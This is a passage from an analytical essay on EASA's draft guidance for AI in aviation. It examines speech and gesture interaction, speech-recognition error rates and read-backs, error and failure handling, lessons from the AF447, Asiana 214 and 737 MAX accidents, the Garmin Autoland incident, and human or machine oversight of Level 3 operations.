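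EASA's use of the term "teaming" may be changing. In Issue 02, it covers all of Level 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* still equated teaming with Level 2 when it reported on NPA 2025-07. In its 2026 conference paper, however, EASA called Level 2 "human-AI cooperation or collaboration", and it used nearly the same words when it announced Proposed Issue 03. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of that draft, applies "human-AI teaming" only to Level 2B. EASA's announcement neither confirms nor rules out this narrower use. If the final text adopts it, Boeing's taxi system would no longer count as teaming, and the term would apply only to systems with some authority of their own, the ones the pilots' association objects to most.

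## How are speech, gesture and other means of interaction specified?

Issue 02 of EASA's guidance has sixteen objectives, HF-10 to HF-25, on how the crew and the system communicate, as when a pilot asks Proxima to take over the radio. Most apply only if the applicant chooses a particular means, such as unscripted speech or gestures. Only the last two, on switching between means, would apply to a system that the crew operate by keyboard and screen. None of the sixteen sets a numerical limit, so the applicant has to propose how often a system may mishear a pilot.

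### Free speech or fixed phrases

EASA distinguishes two kinds of speech. In spoken natural language, people talk to the system as they would to a colleague. Spoken procedural language has a small vocabulary and a strict syntax, like the radio calls between pilots and controllers. A pilot might say "let's get down a bit, eight thousand maybe" in natural language and "descend altitude eight thousand feet" in procedural language.

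With free speech, users don't have to learn a syntax and can ask for clarification in their own words. But EASA warns that it makes misunderstanding more likely, which can lead to operational errors, extra workload and frustration. In the example, "maybe" could mean that the pilot wants an opinion or that she wants the descent to begin. Fixed phrases make clear which parameter the speaker means, what its value is and how the listener should acknowledge it. They also make errors easier to detect. If the recognised command is "descend altitude eight thousand knots", ordinary code can reject it because knots don't measure altitude.

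Fixed phrases are harder to remember, because users have to recall the commands as well as the syntax. Pilots are most likely to forget a command that they need only once a year, during a failure. HF-16 requires a syntax that users can easily learn and apply, but it has no means of compliance. One test would be to ask pilots to recall each command a few months after training.

Free-form speech can also lead people to expect too much of a system. HF-15 requires the system to provide information on its capabilities and limitations, because human-like conversation can produce what EASA calls "erroneous optimistic confidence". The concern seems justified, since a pilot who hears perfect phraseology may well assume that the clearance is right too. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to supply the controller's replies in a transcribed radio conversation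 from a light aircraft's flight around San Francisco Bay. The models reliably reproduced the form of controller speech but fell short on its operational content.

Trials of language-model interfaces in the cockpit are at an early stage. *LeRAAT* (2025) connected a language model to the X-Plane flight simulator, gave it live flight and weather data, and tested it with professional pilots. The paper presents its results as preliminary and as a step towards finding out whether such models belong in a cockpit.

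### When the pilot gets the message wrong

HF-11 and HF-12 concern mistakes by the end user after the system has spoken. In a misunderstanding, the user does not grasp the full literal meaning of the message, perhaps because the radio cut out. In a misinterpretation, the user fills in what was left unsaid, but not with the intended meaning.

Suppose Proxima says, "Tower offers runway 25 left." The pilot has misunderstood if a warning tone drowns out the last word, and has misinterpreted if she hears every word but takes the offer for an instruction and starts to turn.

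The system has to compare her reply with the message to detect the misunderstanding. "Say again", "25 right" or silence would be a clue. EASA also expects the system to monitor her use of the controls, because she may reply correctly and still make the wrong input.

The misinterpretation is harder to detect because the pilot's reply ("25 left, roger") may be perfect, and only her actions reveal the mistake. HF-12 lists three signs: the exchange did not have the expected result, the user makes several similar requests in a short time, or she later corrects an action. The last sign comes too late to help much, because she has already noticed the mistake. Any of the three could also mean that she changed her mind. If the pilot turns towards 25 left, she may simply have accepted the offer. The system therefore needs information about which actions make sense after each message, which is realistic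 only for messages with a few sensible responses. For other messages, it can ask "Accept 25 left?", which adds one more exchange.

HF-13 requires the system to resolve a confirmed mistake. EASA suggests repeating the message with emphasis, asking questions, adding context, speaking louder, or adding a visual or haptic (touch) signal, but it doesn't specify which remedy suits which of the two kinds of mistake. Repetition helps a pilot who missed the word "left", but a pilot who mistook an offer for an instruction would draw the same conclusion from the same words. That pilot needs context, such as "No change unless you accept."

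Speaking louder may also conflict with HF-14, under which the system should not interfere with the user's other communications. The system should take turns and stay silent while the user talks to someone else, although it may interrupt with a higher-priority message. Designers therefore have to rank the messages beforehand, with the altimeter warning above any proposal that only saves time.

HF-10 covers the opposite mistake, when the system mishears the pilot. The system has to acknowledge the pilot's intentions, and EASA wants the interface to be transparent enough for the pilot to detect a wrong interpretation easily. How often pilots will need to catch such errors depends on the quality of speech recognition.

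### How well machines recognise cockpit and radio speech

The usual measure is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of words the system replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds many words.

Nareddy, Ternus and Niebling (2025), in *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription*, tested OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on 85 minutes of cockpit simulator recordings and 130 minutes of interviews with pilots, who mixed German and English. The large version of Whisper had an error rate of 68%, or 52% excluding filler words and differences of format, such as "DELTA" for "D". Further training on part of the recordings reduced this to 26%, which the researchers still consider too high for reliable deployment.

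Error rates in the cockpit may be higher than that figure suggests, because the recordings included the interviews. Before the extra training, the large model's error rate was about 24% on interviews, 49% when crews worked through system failures, and 65% on landing briefings and checklists.

Accents affect speech recognition as much as noise does. Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, trained a small Whisper model on 37 hours of radio speech with Southeast Asian accents. Its error rate was 9.8% on new recordings of the same kind but 57% and 51% on two other collections, one of which contains German, Swiss and French accents. Place names and phraseology also differ between regions, so an applicant's tests of a recogniser in Singapore provide little evidence of how well it would work in Frankfurt. Wee and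 colleagues also cite evidence that removing noise from the audio can make recognition worse.

The word error rate counts every word equally. In the six-word command "turn right heading two seven zero", hearing "left" for "right" gives an error rate of 17%, and so does adding a harmless "ehm". *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) instead judges each error by its consequences. It accepts a read-back that contains "ehm" but rejects one that omits the assigned heading, because without it the controller can't verify the aircraft's track.

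Speech recognition sometimes looks better when judged by meaning rather than by word errors. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reports that language models accurately identified who was speaking and what the pilot intended, even from transcripts with fairly high word error rates. This is encouraging for a system that only needs to know that an aircraft intends to land, but less so for one that sets a heading, where a single wrong digit changes the command. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) weighted errors by operational risk and found that models with reasonable overall results became much less reliable in safety-critical scenarios.

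Speech recognition is particularly weak on callsigns, and a callsign error can send a correct instruction to the wrong aircraft. *ATCCaps* (2026) reports a word error rate of 14.9% on its own radio recordings, with the remaining errors often involving long callsigns and place names. A separate model that matched recordings to callsigns was right about 89% of the time on those recordings, but only about 77% on another collection.

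Context can help a system recognise callsigns. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) used aircraft positions and the commands themselves to recover callsigns, even when the transcript was completely wrong. But a system that relies on context is biased towards likely callsigns. If a controller gives an instruction to an aircraft that nobody would expect to receive it, the system could replace a correctly heard callsign with a more plausible one.

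### What a read-back can catch

Pilots and controllers already guard against mishearing with read-backs, in which the receiver repeats the instruction and the sender listens for mistakes. A cockpit system can do the same. EASA suggests under HF-29, a neighbouring objective on detecting errors, that the system give an audio read-back before it acts, so the user can correct or cancel the input.

Suppose a recogniser gets each word right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all five words of "descend altitude eight thousand feet" right is

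$$0.95^5\approx 0.77$$

Out of 1,000 such commands, it gets about 774 right and 226 wrong. If the pilot catches nine in ten of the wrong read-backs, she has to repeat 203 commands, or about one in five, and 23 wrong commands go through, or about 2%. Some repeats will also go wrong, which raises the final error rate to nearly 3%.

The same calculation with measured error rates gives worse results:

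| Word error rate | Source | Five words all correct | Wrong despite read-back, before repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Illustration | 77% | 2.3% |
| 9.8% | Wee and colleagues, familiar accents | 60% | 4.0% |
| 14.9% | *ATCCaps*, own recordings | 45% | 5.5% |
| 26.3% | Nareddy and colleagues, after training | 22% | 7.8% |

These figures are rough because they count every word error as a wrong command, which overstates the number of wrong commands, and because the nine in ten is an assumption. A pilot who expects to hear "eight thousand" may also hear it when the system says something else.

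The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because noise affects several words at once. Suppose the cockpit is quiet for nine commands out of ten and noisy for the tenth, and the recogniser misses 1% of words in quiet and 41% in noise. The average is still 5%, but the recogniser gets 95% of commands completely right in quiet and only 7% in noise. Overall, 86% of commands are correct, which is better than the 77% under independence but hides the failure in noise. Noise also tends to occur when something has gone wrong, such as when a warning horn is sounding or a pilot is speaking through an oxygen mask.

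The horn also undermines the read-back, because a pilot who can't make herself heard over it will have difficulty hearing the reply. If she catches only half of the wrong read-backs, about 46% of commands in the noisy cockpit will go wrong unnoticed. Repeating the command doesn't help much while the horn continues, or if the recogniser handles her accent badly. *SCOPE* (2026) proposes a language model to monitor read-backs in air traffic control, but a monitor that listens to the same audio would be affected by the same noise.

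Showing the read-back on a display avoids part of the problem. The read-back should also state the command the system is about to carry out, not just the words it heard. If the pilot says "make it two five zero", a transcript would look correct even if the system had interpreted the number as a heading when she meant a speed.

### Which functions voice could command alone

EASA doesn't say which functions users may command by voice alone. At the illustrative rate of 2.3% unnoticed errors, a crew who gave 40 voice commands per flight would have about one such error per flight. That may be tolerable for calling up an airport chart, since the pilot sees a wrong chart at once and can ask again. For a change of altitude or heading, the pilot should confirm the command another way, such as by pressing a button. The crew shouldn't be able to shut down an engine by voice, because a wrong command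 could be disastrous and the failure that prompts the shutdown is likely to be noisy.

A pilot can turn an altitude knob in a couple of seconds, so a spoken command followed by a button press would save little time. Voice input is more useful when it replaces many keystrokes. For example, "Load the approach for 25 left" prepares several entries that the pilot can review on the screen before activating them.

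### Gestures

EASA treats gesture as a one-way language from the user to the system, consisting of body or eye movements. Under HF-17, each gesture should have an intuitive link to its command. Opposite commands should have opposite gestures, such as a finger pointing up for climb and down for descend, and a given meaning should always use the same gesture. The system should accept gestures from either hand, not require a gesture when the user's hands are busy, and offer a way to cancel. EASA also warns that gestures differ between cultures.

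HF-18 requires the system to ignore unintentional gestures, and HF-19 requires it to recognise intentional ones. These requirements conflict because a stricter recogniser ignores more accidental movements but also misses more commands. Suppose a pilot makes 200 ordinary hand movements an hour and gives two commands by gesture. If the system recognises both commands but also mistakes 1% of the ordinary movements for commands, half of the commands it detects will be false. A deliberate starting signal, such as holding down a button, would remove most of these errors, but it would occupy a hand.

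Eye movements are even harder to use as commands, since a pilot looks at an instrument to read it. They are better suited to selecting the object of a spoken command. For example, a pilot could look at Birch on a map and say "show weather".

Under HF-20, the system acknowledges a gesture through whichever channel is free, for example with a pulsing green light or a spoken reply. Designers should avoid red, which the flight-deck rules reserve for warnings.

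### Choosing and customising the channel

HF-24 requires the system to combine or adapt its channels to suit the task and the situation. EASA expects it to use voice when the user's hands are busy, and visual or haptic signals when the user is listening to something else. Both conditions apply to a pilot who is hand-flying an approach while the controller speaks, and her eyes are busy too. EASA doesn't say which channel should take priority in that case. The system could hold back everything that isn't urgent, or make the visual message very quick to read. *ATCion* (2026) explores the second option with icons that support communication between the cockpit and air traffic control.

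HF-21 requires that users can switch off free speech and use other means of interaction instead. Muting the system isn't enough, because the information still has to reach the user. EASA's text contradicts itself on fixed phrases. Under HF-21, EASA writes that they are not an alternative when noise or a stressed voice degrades free speech, but under HF-23 it wants the system to switch to them when performance degrades.

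The right response to a problem with spoken commands depends on the cause. If the system hears the words but can't work out what the pilot wants, fixed phrases should help. If a horn drowns out the pilot's voice, a smaller vocabulary may help a little, but a keyboard is safer. HF-22 requires the system to assess how well the dialogue is going but doesn't specify how. An obvious measure is the number of commands that succeed at the first attempt, but it reveals a problem only after several failures. A noise measurement could trigger the switch to fixed phrases or a keyboard earlier.

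HF-25 covers customisation and requires the system to adapt its means of interaction automatically to the situation and to the user's state and perceived preferences. The means of compliance, which EASA mislabels as HF-24, allow for personal settings as well as momentary changes in workload or stress. The system should at first propose switching to another means of interaction, and the user can override the proposal. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a language-model guidance system that adapts to the pilot's neural state, and reports tests on novice and expert pilots.

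If a system switches automatically between voice and screen, a pilot who doesn't know which to expect may miss a message. HF-25 doesn't mention this risk, though CS 25.1302 requires predictable behaviour. A preference for voice or text could safely determine how routine messages arrive, but urgent warnings should always arrive in the same way.

### A requirement that a system could fail

To test any of this, an applicant has to turn the objectives into something measurable. A requirement for spoken altitude commands might read:

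> When a pilot speaks a command to change the selected altitude, the system shall speak and display the altitude it is about to set, with its unit, within two seconds of the pilot's last word. It shall leave the selected altitude unchanged until the pilot presses the confirm button. To test this, 30 pilots with the accents expected in service each give 100 commands, half in a quiet cockpit and half with recorded noise and a warning horn. The system passes if it never changes the altitude before the pilot presses the button and if at least 1,425 of the 1,500 read-backs in each condition are correct and on time.

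The read-back comes from HF-10, which requires the system to acknowledge the user's intention and let her detect a wrong interpretation. The combined use of speech and display comes from HF-24, and the wait before acting comes from HF-29. The button is included because voice alone is a weak means of interaction. The figures are invented, and an applicant would have to justify them based on the consequences of an error.

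The limits for quiet and noise are separate, so a system that is right 99% of the time in quiet and 91% of the time in noise fails, even though it averages 95%.

If the system never changes the altitude without a button press in 3,000 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of such changes is below about 1 in 1,000. A hundred commands from the same pilot are not fully independent, so the assurance is weaker. However, ordinary code can enforce the wait for the button, and engineers can trace that code to the requirement as usual. Testers would need another test, with planted errors, to measure how many wrong read-backs pilots notice before they press the button.

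## What happens when the person, the system or the link between them fails?

Some pilots will press a confirm button without noticing that the read-back is wrong, however good the speech recogniser is. Issue 02 accepts that such errors will happen. Five of its objectives (HF-26 to HF-30) deal with end-user errors, and four (HF-31 to HF-34) deal with system failures.

### Errors that come with AI

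EASA goes through the usual types of human error and predicts how AI will affect each one. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of error | What AI changes, according to EASA | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Users act on a wrong output without evaluating it | The captain diverts to Birch, where the hospital has closed |
| Omission | Users think the system has a task that is really theirs | Nobody answers the radio |
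| Slip | Users have more outputs to acknowledge and approve | A pilot touches "accept" when she means "reject" |
| Lapse | Users forget to look things up because the AI "has it covered" | The crew never ask for newer weather |
| Mistake | Users misapply a solution or rely on an outdated model | The crew use a ranking meant for medical diversions after an engine failure |

EASA expects errors of commission to become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and then 2B. An increase in errors is plausible, but they may be errors of omission instead. If the diversion adviser only recommends Birch, a captain who accepts bad advice errs by acting on it. Once the system loads the route by itself, her error is failing to stop it. An applicant who counts only wrong actions in a simulator would therefore miss many of the errors at Level 2.

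EASA also treats slips as outside CS 25.1302, but the rule excludes only errors of skill in flying by hand. A slip such as touching the wrong button on a screen isn't one of those, so applicants would be unwise to assume that the existing rule ignores it.

Under HF-26, the applicant should minimise errors caused by the design. The means of compliance are to study the users, keep the interface simple and consistent, and test it with as wide a range of users as possible. The design team should include data scientists, domain experts, ethicists and user experience designers. A company could do all of this and still produce a confusing display, so the test results matter more than who took part.

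HF-27 concerns errors in teamwork, for which EASA coins the term human-AI resource management, by analogy with the crew resource management that pilots learn. One of its examples gives a standard of comparison, which is rare in Issue 02. If an AI-based system replaces one of two people, the new cross-checking procedures should be at least as effective as those of the two-person team. An authority could test this by planting errors. If two-pilot crews catch 80 out of 100, a single pilot with Proxima should catch at least 80.

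HF-27 also requires user trials to show that the system's situation representation matches the end user's situation awareness, at both Level 2A and Level 2B. This is stricter than EASA's definition of cooperation (Level 2A), which doesn't require a shared view, but it is sensible. If a taxi system has registered a clearance to cross a runway and the captain heard an instruction to hold short of it, the mismatch is dangerous at either level. The trials should measure how quickly the system or the user exposes such a mismatch.

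### Catching the errors that remain

HF-28 requires the system to tolerate errors, HF-29 requires it to create opportunities to detect them, and HF-30 requires it to inform the user efficiently once it has detected one. The simplest check is on format, such as whether an entry contains digits where digits are required. This check would miss the error of the pilot who set her altimeter to 1008 when the controller had given 998, because 1008 is an ordinary setting. Detecting that error requires comparing the setting with the controller's message.

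EASA's "usage patterns" come closer to this. When an aircraft enters the busy airspace around an airport, the crew normally change radio frequency, and the system may remind them if they haven't. The reminder will sometimes be wrong, for example when the controller has asked the crew to stay on the old frequency.

When the system finds an error, EASA wants it to suggest a correction if appropriate, accept the new value by the same method or another, confirm that value and allow for a second mistake. A suggestion should include something the pilot can check, such as "Controller gave 998", because "Did you mean 998?" is easy to accept without checking.

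### When the system fails

HF-31 requires the system to diagnose a failure and present the relevant information, including what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output. The system should then propose a solution (HF-32) and carry it out once the user confirms (HF-33). Parts of EASA's guidance seem better suited to an office computer, such as telling users when normal service will resume and where to get support. That information is useful to a maintenance planner but not to a pilot on final approach, who needs a message closer to "Voice input lost. Use keyboard."

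These objectives work best for failures that are easy to recognise, such as a dead microphone. When a network gives a wrong answer with high confidence, every component is running normally and the system has no fault to diagnose, so protection against such errors has to come from outside the network.

For safety risk mitigation, EASA asks the applicant to decide whether gaps in explainability or learning assurance leave too much risk (SRM-01) and, if they do, to add protection (SRM-02). One option is to monitor the learned component's output, disable the component when the output looks wrong, and switch to a traditional backup. For the diversion adviser, ordinary code could block any airport whose runway is too short and instead show a plain list of airports sorted by distance. EASA may require the backup to be independent of the learned component. It does not let applicants use the added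 protection to make up for a weak safety, security or ethics assessment.

Another option under SRM-02 is a switch for turning the AI function off. That is enough for a system that recommends airports, because the captain can go back to choosing one herself. But if someone switches off a taxi system at 20 knots, a person has to start steering the aircraft immediately. Level 2 guarantees that the user can take control, but none of the nine objectives on errors and failures specifies how much warning she must get when the system gives up control, or whether it must keep steering until she has taken over.

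### Three accidents with conventional automation

Aviation has long experience of people who had to understand automation suddenly. None of the accidents below involved machine learning.

#### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls reverted to a mode with fewer protections. According to the BEA's *Final Report* (2012), a presentation by France's accident investigation bureau, the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. According to the times in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the sequence began, and the crew never diagnosed the stall.

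AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) reported that the stall warning sounded more than 70 times. But the warning did not work when the measured speed was below 60 knots, as it was for much of the descent, according to *Aviation Safety* magazine. A pilot who correctly lowered the nose and gained speed could therefore bring the warning back.

The flight director, which displays steering commands to the pilot, added to the confusion. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) describes how the pilot flying may have obeyed its commands to raise the nose. According to the aviation blogger Agarwal, the BEA recommended reviewing the flight director's design so that in a stall it would either disengage permanently or show "appropriate orders".

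A diagnosis of the kind HF-31 requires would have helped this crew, but the flight director would still have been giving them conflicting guidance. A system that reports a failure should also remove any guidance that the failure has made unsafe, but Issue 02 doesn't explicitly require this.

The flight recorder had not stored what the flight director showed, so investigators had to reconstruct it. HF-34 requires only that the system inform users that it keeps failure logs. For an AI-based system, the logs should include every recommendation and explanation displayed, because otherwise investigators can't tell what the crew were responding to.

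The BEA (2012) also reported that EASA's test pilots afterwards tried blocked speed probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the earlier severity rating of "major", two steps below catastrophic. That rating may be fair for most crews, but a test pilot who knows that the probes are about to fail is better prepared than two co-pilots surprised by the failure at night over the Atlantic. When an applicant claims a milder rating for an AI-based system because the crew will cope, EASA should ask whether the pilots in the trial knew that the failure was coming.

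In December 2010, EASA told crews in this situation not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeed had been plausible for 30 seconds, because the aircraft might otherwise pitch sharply. HF-31 to HF-33 cover diagnosis and repair but give no equivalent test for when a recovered AI function is fit to use again.

#### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco. The pilot flying had wanted to descend faster, but the autopilot mode he selected started a climb because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel (NTSB, *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, 2014). He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it doesn't control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change.

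The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put the crew's handling of the approach first among the causes. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had contributed by inadequately describing the complexities of the automation. The NTSB (2014) asked for better training on the autothrottle's logic and for a training manual that explains when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed.

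HOLD is an accurate name for a mode, but a pilot who doesn't know its logic may well think that the aircraft is holding its speed. "Autothrottle not controlling speed" would state the consequence directly. ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* quotes the NTSB's acting chairman, Hart, as saying that good design also means "minimizing surprises and uncertainties". By that standard, when a Level 2 system changes its own tasks in flight, the display should show each change as something the pilot now has to do.

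#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor activated a flight control function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the Lion Air crew had never heard of it. The safety assessment had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the symptoms as a familiar type of trim failure and follow the procedure for it.

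Boeing told airlines about the function after the first accident, but the second still happened. Crews need to know that a function exists to understand a message about its failure, but knowing this doesn't guarantee that they will respond quickly while several other warnings are sounding. An applicant who relies on a quick response should test it with everything else the fault would set off, and with pilots who don't know which fault to expect.

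### Sixteen seconds

How long a person has to respond near the ground follows from the geometry of the approach. An aircraft at speed *V* on a descent path of angle γ reaches the ground from height *h* after

$$t=\frac{h}{V\sin\gamma}$$

An aircraft flying a standard three-degree approach at 140 knots, or about 236 feet a second, loses about 12 feet of height every second. From 200 feet, it would reach the ground in about 16 seconds. The crew have less time than that to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, because the aircraft keeps sinking for a moment after the pilot starts to climb away. The right-hand column of the table reserves an assumed 50 feet for this.

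| Height | Seconds to the ground | Seconds left for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 40 | 36 |
| 300 feet | 24 | 20 |
| 200 feet | 16 | 12 |
| 100 feet | 8 | 4 |

If a pilot takes two seconds to notice an alert, five to understand it, three to decide and two to act, the response uses all 12 seconds available at 200 feet. A spoken explanation of a dozen words takes about five seconds, during which the aircraft descends about 60 feet. At this height, the alert should start with the action ("Go around") and give the reason once the aircraft is climbing.

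Average response times are a poor basis for a safety case. Suppose half of all pilots complete the four steps within 8 seconds, and that the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a spread of 0.5. The average is then about 9 seconds, well within the limit. The share of pilots who need more than 12.1 seconds is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(12.1/8)}{0.5}\right)\approx 0.20$$

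where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One pilot in five would be too late. At 300 feet, the same calculation gives about 3%. An applicant can therefore gain more by detecting a problem 100 feet earlier than by trimming a few words from the alert, although an earlier alert will also be wrong more often.

The accidents show that crews can fail at different steps of the four. The Air France crew had more than four minutes but never completed the second step. The Asiana crew realised that they were too low and too slow, but the NTSB found that they then delayed the go-around. A requirement that gives only a total time would not distinguish between these failures, which need different remedies. Better information helps a crew to understand the situation, while a crew who hesitate are more likely to benefit from learning a rule in advance, so that they don't have to decide at the time.

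### A King Air that reported an incapacitated pilot

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is conventional automation without machine learning. In an emergency, it takes full control of a small aircraft, selects an airport, radios air traffic control and lands. Garmin confirmed to King Air Magazine that the system was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air built in 1984 and retrofitted with the system ten months earlier.

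The aircraft left Aspen, Colorado, on 20 December with two pilots and no passengers. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reported that the aircraft lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated automatically. The system landed the aircraft near Denver and nobody was hurt. *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the automated radio calls gave "pilot incapacitation" as the reason.

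The operator confirmed that both pilots had been conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). They had put on oxygen masks and, after some initial confusion, chose to monitor the system rather than disengage it because the flying conditions were complex. By the time the operator confirmed this, the false report that the pilots were incapacitated had spread, including in the headline of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*.

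AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* (2025) describes Autoland as activating automatically if the pilot becomes unresponsive, for example from lack of oxygen. But an unresponsive pilot may not be incapacitated, since a pilot who is busy with a mask may not touch the controls for a while. The radio call reported incapacitation as a fact when it was only an inference. A more careful call might have been "Cabin pressure lost. No pilot response. Emergency landing, runway 30." It would take no longer to say, and the controller would know that somebody on board might still be able to answer.

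The mistake was probably harmless that day, because controllers who believe both pilots are unconscious will clear the airspace, as the landing required. But HF-31 to HF-34 cover only what the system presents to its end user. The controller who hears the radio call isn't the end user of the aircraft's system, so those objectives don't require the call to be accurate. An applicant with an AI-based version should treat controllers as a separate audience and give conscious pilots a simple way to correct the message.

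It may still be right for such a system to activate when in doubt. Suppose the system lands safely 99% of the time, capable pilots do so 99.99% of the time, and incapacitated pilots never do. If pilots always let the system finish, it saves more flights than it loses when more than about 1 in 100 activations involve an incapacitated crew.

Proposed Issue 03 apparently provides for this kind of benefit. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, reports that a system shown to make operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one step. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. An AI-based Autoland would be an obvious candidate, but the applicant would need to know how often it takes over from pilots who could have landed.

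### Level 3, with the person remote or absent

On the King Air, two pilots could have disengaged the system. If both had been unconscious, nobody on board could have overseen it, and an AI-based version would in effect have been operating at Level 3. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 describes Level 3 operations as ones in which the end user is "either remotely present, or not present".

According to the blog post, EASA designed two forms of oversight for Level 3 to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a person monitoring the system. EASA's announcement uses neither term.

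Remote oversight has a more serious version of the weakness of HF-31. The supervisor gets involved only if the system detects that it needs help, so she never reviews errors it makes with high confidence. She also starts without knowing the flight's situation, so the 12 seconds at 200 feet are far too short for her to step in. Near the ground, the aircraft therefore needs to be able to respond safely without her.

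One supervisor will probably watch several aircraft. If each of ten drones raises an alert every two hours on average and each alert takes her three minutes, she is busy a quarter of the time, so about one alert in four arrives while she is dealing with another. With twenty drones, about half of them do. These figures assume that alerts come at random, but a thunderstorm would affect many drones at once.

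The data link can also fail, and then neither the alert nor her command gets through. The applicant has to decide beforehand what the aircraft will do then, for example continue, return or land at the nearest suitable place. The supervisor and the controllers have to know that decision so that they don't have to guess what the aircraft is about to do.

Delegating oversight to a second system avoids relying on a supervisor who may be tired or busy, but the value of this depends on how independent the second system is of the first. Suppose the main system makes a dangerous error on 1 flight in 1,000 and the overseer misses 1 in 100 of these errors. If the failures are independent, 1 flight in 100,000 has an undetected error. Now suppose that a tenth of the main system's errors come from a shared cause, such as fog on a camera that both systems use, and that the overseer misses all of those.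 The figure rises to about 11 in 100,000. Separate sensors and separately collected training data would matter more here than a more capable overseer.

The wording of Article 14 alone makes it doubtful that a machine overseer can satisfy it. The copy of the provision in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight* requires a design that lets "natural persons" oversee a high-risk system effectively for as long as it is in use, and software is not a natural person.

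EASA could defend the use of a machine overseer in two ways. First, Article 14 says the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, and a machine that reacts in half a second may do that better than a person who takes thirty seconds to intervene. But this reasoning would let any sufficiently reliable machine replace the people the article requires. Second, the Act requires aviation rules only to take Article 14 into account, which gives EASA some room to adapt it. This argument is stronger, but it shows that EASA may depart from the article's wording, not that a machine overseer satisfies it.

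It is also unsettled who remains responsible for a decision or action in advanced automation. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants this question but doesn't answer it. It warns in the same paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

An operator could follow Article 14 more closely by having a person on the ground supervise the machine overseer, with the information and authority needed to stop the operation. That person would add little unless they could notice trouble without waiting for an alert. But an operation with such a supervisor is hard to distinguish from Level 3A. Level 3B by definition has no human supervision, so it would still depend on how far EASA may depart from the article.

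## What do experiments with pilots show?

A captain using a diversion adviser can question every recommendation, whereas a remote supervisor waits for alerts. EASA's explainability objectives are based on the assumption that showing the captain the reasons for a recommendation will help. Researchers have tested this assumption with professional pilots for more than a decade, usually on the task of choosing an airport after something has gone wrong.

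Experiments with pilots measure different effects of explanations. Pilots may like, trust or understand a system more when it gives reasons. They may make better decisions, or equally good ones in less time. They may also get better at rejecting wrong advice, but this can get worse while the other measures improve. For example, if a system is right nine times out of ten, a pilot who accepts all its recommendations will be quick, content and usually right, but will also accept every wrong one. Only an experiment in which the system gives bad advice can show whether explanations help pilots reject it, and few experiments have included any.

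### NASA's emergency landing planner

NASA developed its Emergency Landing Planner for crews of damaged aircraft. The planner searches for routes to nearby runways, estimates the risks of each route, approach and landing, and ranks the options. It uses conventional planning methods, not machine learning, and the studies of it are old, but its displays resemble what EASA later asked for.

In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014), 12 commercial pilots worked through six diversion problems around Denver. The first version of the display showed only facts, such as the weather and the runway length. The second added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing on the first attempt, for example 34%. The third also gave the reasons in words, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing. Each pilot used all three versions, clicking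 through slides with no aircraft to fly and no time limit.

The pilots trusted the planner more when it showed its reasons than when it showed only facts. All 12 preferred the version with reasons, and one said it had helped him catch something he would otherwise have missed.

In three of the six problems, the planner lacked a fact that the pilots had. In one, a passenger needed medical care, but the planner had no information about the patient and rated the airports on landing risk. Ho and colleagues compared each pilot's ranking of the airports with the planner's and with a group ranking that combined the choices of all 12 pilots. In the table, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

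| Agreement between a pilot's ranking and | Facts only | Facts and estimate | Facts, estimate and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's, when it had all the facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The planner's, when it lacked a fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
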